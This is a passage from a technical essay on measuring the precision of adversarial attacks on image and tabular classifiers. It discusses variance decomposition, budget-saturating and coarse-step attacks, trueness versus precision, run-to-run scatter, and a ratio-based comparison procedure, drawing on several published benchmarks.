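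Siedel and colleagues plotted each image's distance separately instead of relying on variance, for which they give no figures. The plot let them see that the scattered distances were also too large. The choice of norm may explain part of the scatter, since the elastic-net attack's L1 and L2 penalties do little to keep the largest single change small.

### Splitting the variance

Each attack distance a is the sum of the minimum distance m and the excess distance e. Its variance is therefore

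Var(a) = Var(m) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(m, e).

The covariance Cov(m, e) is positive if the attack makes larger errors on inputs with larger minimum distances, and negative if it makes larger errors on inputs with smaller ones. In the ten-input example, attack A overestimates every distance by 10%, and attack B finds the exact distance for every input except one, where it returns 1.5 instead of 0.5.

| Attack | Var(m) | Var(e) | 2 Cov(m, e) | Var(a) |
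|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.0051 | +0.102 | 0.617 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

The variance of A's errors is about one eighteenth that of B's, yet the raw variance of A's distances is larger. A's errors grow with the minimum distance, which spreads its distances further apart. B's only error is on an easy input, so its errors covary negatively with the minimum distance. This lowers B's raw variance by more than the error adds, leaving it below the variance of the true minimum distances.

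As an attack improves, the covariance becomes more important relative to the variance of the excess. If A overestimated by 5% instead of 10%, that variance would fall to a quarter of its value, but the covariance would only halve. For a good attack, raw variance therefore depends much more on which inputs have the errors than on how much the errors vary.

Raw spread can still expose a bad attack. The covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), and it follows that

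SD(e) ≥ |SD(a) − SD(m)|.

An attack whose distances are much more or much less scattered than the minimum distances must have very uneven errors. This supports rating an attack poorly if its spread is extremely wide, but a spread close to the true one doesn't show that the errors are even. B's distances have a standard deviation of 0.707 and the minimum distances have one of 0.714, so the formula only establishes that the standard deviation of B's errors is at least 0.007, when it is actually 0.3.

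### An attack with no spread at all

Suppose an attack has a budget of 3 and always uses all of it. It flips all ten inputs at a distance of 3, so its distances have a variance of 0, but they contain no information about the minimum distances. Its excess over each minimum distance m is 3 − m, which varies as much as m does, with a variance of 0.51. That is 100 times the variance of A's excess.

This happened when He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers of records such as loan applications and medical measurements in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. They ran the fast gradient sign method and PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on three models for each of five datasets. The mean L∞ distance was 0.3000 in 29 of the 30 results and 0.2999 in the other. No perturbation could exceed 0.3, so nearly all must have been that size.

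DeepFool's mean L∞ distance ranged from 0.109 to 0.568 across all the datasets and models, so the minimum distances were clearly not all 0.3. On an income dataset with a linear classifier, its mean was only 0.109, yet it succeeded 85.3% of the time, slightly more often than the fast gradient sign method at 84.8%. Because they had set the budget themselves, He and colleagues expected the constant 0.3 and don't present it as a sign of precision.

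A reader who sees only the average distance could mistake the attack's budget for a measurement. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's proximity as the average distance between the inputs and their adversarial versions. In this benchmark, the fast gradient sign method uses its full budget in one step, so its L∞ proximity mainly reflects which of the seven budgets, from 0.01 to 1, it was given.

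### Coarse steps make distances cluster

Attacks that stop at the first label change can have a milder version of the same problem. In early-stopped PGD under L∞, each step moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount. If the direction doesn't reverse, the distance is a whole multiple of that amount. Siedel and colleagues plotted the distances for 50 images at several step sizes. With large steps, the distances bunched at a few values, all too high.

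The ten-input example shows how this affects the variance. Suppose an attack moves straight towards the nearest boundary point in equal steps and stops once it reaches or passes the boundary. The distance it finds for each input is then the minimum distance rounded up to a multiple of the step size.

| Step size | Mean excess | Variance of excess | Raw variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
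| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0 |

The errors get larger and more uneven with every increase in step size, but the raw variance first rises and then falls. With a step size of 1, seven of the ten inputs have the same distance, 1, so the attack seems more consistent than an exact attack. With a step size of 3, the first step flips every label, so the result is the same as for the attack that always uses its full budget.

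Rounding up adds about half a step on average when the steps are small compared with the spread of the distances. Siedel and colleagues chose an L∞ step of 0.0003, which adds about 0.00015, or about 3% of the standard model's mean distance of 0.0052. A step of one grey level would add about 0.002, or 38%. Evaluators can check for this problem by counting the distinct values in the list of distances, or by halving the step size and seeing whether the mean falls.

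### A low spread reported as consistency

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *L-AutoDA*, interpret a low standard deviation as consistency. They had GPT-3.5, a large language model, write and revise attack programs over 20 generations. The best program needs only the classifier's output label. They compared it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with three other attacks, including the Boundary Attack, a random search that also uses only labels. They counted an attack on an image as successful if its L2 distance was below 0.5.

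| Queries | L-AutoDA: mean (SD) | L-AutoDA: success | Boundary Attack: mean (SD) | Boundary Attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.52 (0.13) | 0.0% | 1.91 (1.27) | 14.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.62 (0.14) | 0.5% | 1.09 (0.79) | 26.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.34 (0.24) | 80.3% | 0.45 (0.33) | 65.5% |

L-AutoDA has the smallest standard deviation at every query count. Guo and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive to differences between images and therefore a robust choice, although they acknowledge that this may lead to fewer early successes.

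The figures for 2,500 queries suggest a different explanation, that L-AutoDA's search had probably shrunk all the perturbations at a similar rate without yet getting close to most images' boundaries. The Boundary Attack had found perturbations smaller than 0.5 for 147 images, while L-AutoDA had found none that small. L-AutoDA's distances were nearly all close to 1.5, so on those 147 images they were usually too high by about 1 or more.

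Between 2,500 and 10,000 queries, L-AutoDA's mean distance fell by more than three quarters, but its standard deviation rose from 0.13 to 0.24. The standard deviation went from 9% of the mean to 69%, close to the Boundary Attack's 74%. This larger spread was a sign of progress, because an attack that measures distances well has to reproduce how they differ between images.

L-AutoDA is still the better attack at 10,000 queries because it has a lower mean distance and a higher success rate, but its low standard deviation isn't evidence that it's better.

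### Trueness and precision

In measurement science, trueness means that the average error is close to zero, and precision means that the errors differ little from one another. For an attack, the mean excess measures trueness and the scatter of the excess measures precision.

Attacks A and B are equally true, since both have a mean excess of 0.1, but A is much more precise. An attack that added exactly 0.5 to every minimum distance would be perfectly precise but not at all true. Its raw variance would be 0.51, the same as a perfect attack's, because adding a constant doesn't change the variance.

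Consistent errors are easier to correct. An evaluator could subtract the constant 0.5 or divide A's distances by 1.1, but couldn't correct B's distances this way without knowing which input has the error. Marro and Lombardi argue that, because such corrections are possible, an attack used to check whether an input is robust only has to come predictably close to the boundary.

They also tested how well such corrections work. Using the exact distances for each of their 18 small networks, they fitted lines that predict a chosen quantile of the true distance from the attack distance. For example, 1% of the true distances should fall below the 1% line. On images left out of the fit, the actual share was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 tests and about 4% in the other. The 99% line was less reliable. On one MNIST network, about 10% of the true distances were above it instead of 1%. This error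 matters less because the attack distance is already a guaranteed upper limit on the true distance.

Marro and Lombardi fitted each line to the exact distances for one network, and the correction may not carry over to another. On MNIST, their attacks overestimated the exact distance by 4.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across networks. Dividing a new network's estimates by 1.041 would therefore often leave an error of a percentage point or two, even if that network resembled the old ones.

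Whether an attack counts as precise also depends on whether the evaluator measures error as the difference from the minimum distance or as a ratio to it. A always finds a distance 1.1 times the minimum, so its excess ranges from 0.02 to 0.28. The attack that adds 0.5 has a constant excess, but its ratio runs from 1.18 on the hardest input to 3.5 on the easiest. Ratios are usually more practical because they allow comparisons between norms and models. They become unstable when the minimum distance is tiny, and they are undefined when it is 0, as it is for inputs the model already misclassifies.

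### Scatter across repeated runs

So far, every comparison has used one run per input. Many attacks begin at a random point or take random steps, so another run on the same input may give a different distance. Suppose the minimum is 0.5 and five runs return 0.52, 0.53, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.79. Their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation is 0.1. The best run is only 4% above the minimum, but a single run could easily have been 20% or more above it, as two of these five were.

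Scatter between runs and scatter between inputs have different remedies, and one run per input can't separate them. Consider two attacks whose errors are always exactly 1.0 when they occur:

- The first makes the error on the same one of the ten inputs in every run.
- The second has a 10% chance of making it on any input in any run.

In a single run, both attacks have an expected mean excess of 0.1 and could easily return the same list of distances. If the evaluator runs each attack five times and keeps the smallest distance for every input, the first attack doesn't improve, but the second fails on an input only if all five runs fail, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

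Both kinds of error occur in practice. In the 2017 comparison with exact distances, Carlini and colleagues found that errors clustered on particular images and that random steps helped little. But the attack combinations that Scionis and colleagues built depend heavily on restarts from random points, which received 9,300 of the 12,000 queries per image under L1, 8,700 under L∞ and 4,000 under L2. The selection procedure added queries only where they improved the result, so some restarts must have found smaller perturbations than earlier runs had.

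An attack with no random element returns the same distance every time, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, but that distance is not necessarily accurate. In the curved example, DeepFool stops 20% too far away on every run.

### Comparing attacks input by input

A sound test of precision has to remove the variation in the minimum distances before it looks at the spread. An evaluator can do this in five steps:

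1. Run all the attacks on the same model and inputs, with the same norm and query limit. Leave out inputs that the model already misclassifies.
2. Find a reference distance for each input. Use the exact minimum if a solver can compute it, and otherwise the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found.
3. Divide each attack distance by the reference for that input, and count a failed attack as an infinite ratio.
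4. Report the median and the 90% quantile of the ratios, along with the largest one.
5. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, and report how much the distances vary on the same input before merging them.

The table applies steps 2 to 4 to the attacks from the example, with the exact minimum as the reference.

| Attack | Raw variance | Median ratio | 90% quantile of ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
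| Always returns 3 | 0 | 3.54 | 7.5 | 15 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Steps of 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| A | 0.617 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Among these attacks, the lower the variance, the larger the worst error. Real attacks won't usually follow this pattern so exactly, but it is mathematically possible.

The largest ratio belongs in the report because B's error affects one input in ten, just few enough that it doesn't change the 90% quantile. On a large test set, though, the largest ratio may come from a single odd image, so a 99% quantile or a plot of all the ratios would be more informative.

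A reference taken from the pool hides any error that all its attacks share. If A and B were the only attacks in the pool, the reference for the input at 0.5 would be A's distance of 0.55, and B's ratio there would fall from 3 to 2.73. A's ratio would be 1, even though its distance is 10% too high.

In step 5, the query limit has to cover all of an attack's runs together. Merging the runs is right for estimating the minimum distance, but it hides how unreliable a single run is.

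Published benchmarks take several of these steps. Both *AttackBench* and Scionis et al. compare attacks on the same inputs and against the attack frontier, but the Attack Optimality Index reports only an attack's average closeness to that frontier. Marro and Lombardi go further on precision by using exact distances and reporting how predictable the errors are, but their main results pool seven attacks.

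For each attack that supports restarts, Scionis and colleagues use one seed and then five more, but they keep only the smallest distance for each image. The ± figures in their results describe variation between models, not between runs. The researchers could calculate the variation between runs from the distances they recorded before merging them.

The variation between models is still informative, because the index compares each model's distances with that model's own frontier. Under L2, the largest combination of attacks scored between 98.4% and 99.95% on the 13 test models, while AutoAttack scored between 93.7% and 99.99%. Here the narrower range suggests that the combination is more consistent, though AutoAttack's scores are only approximate.
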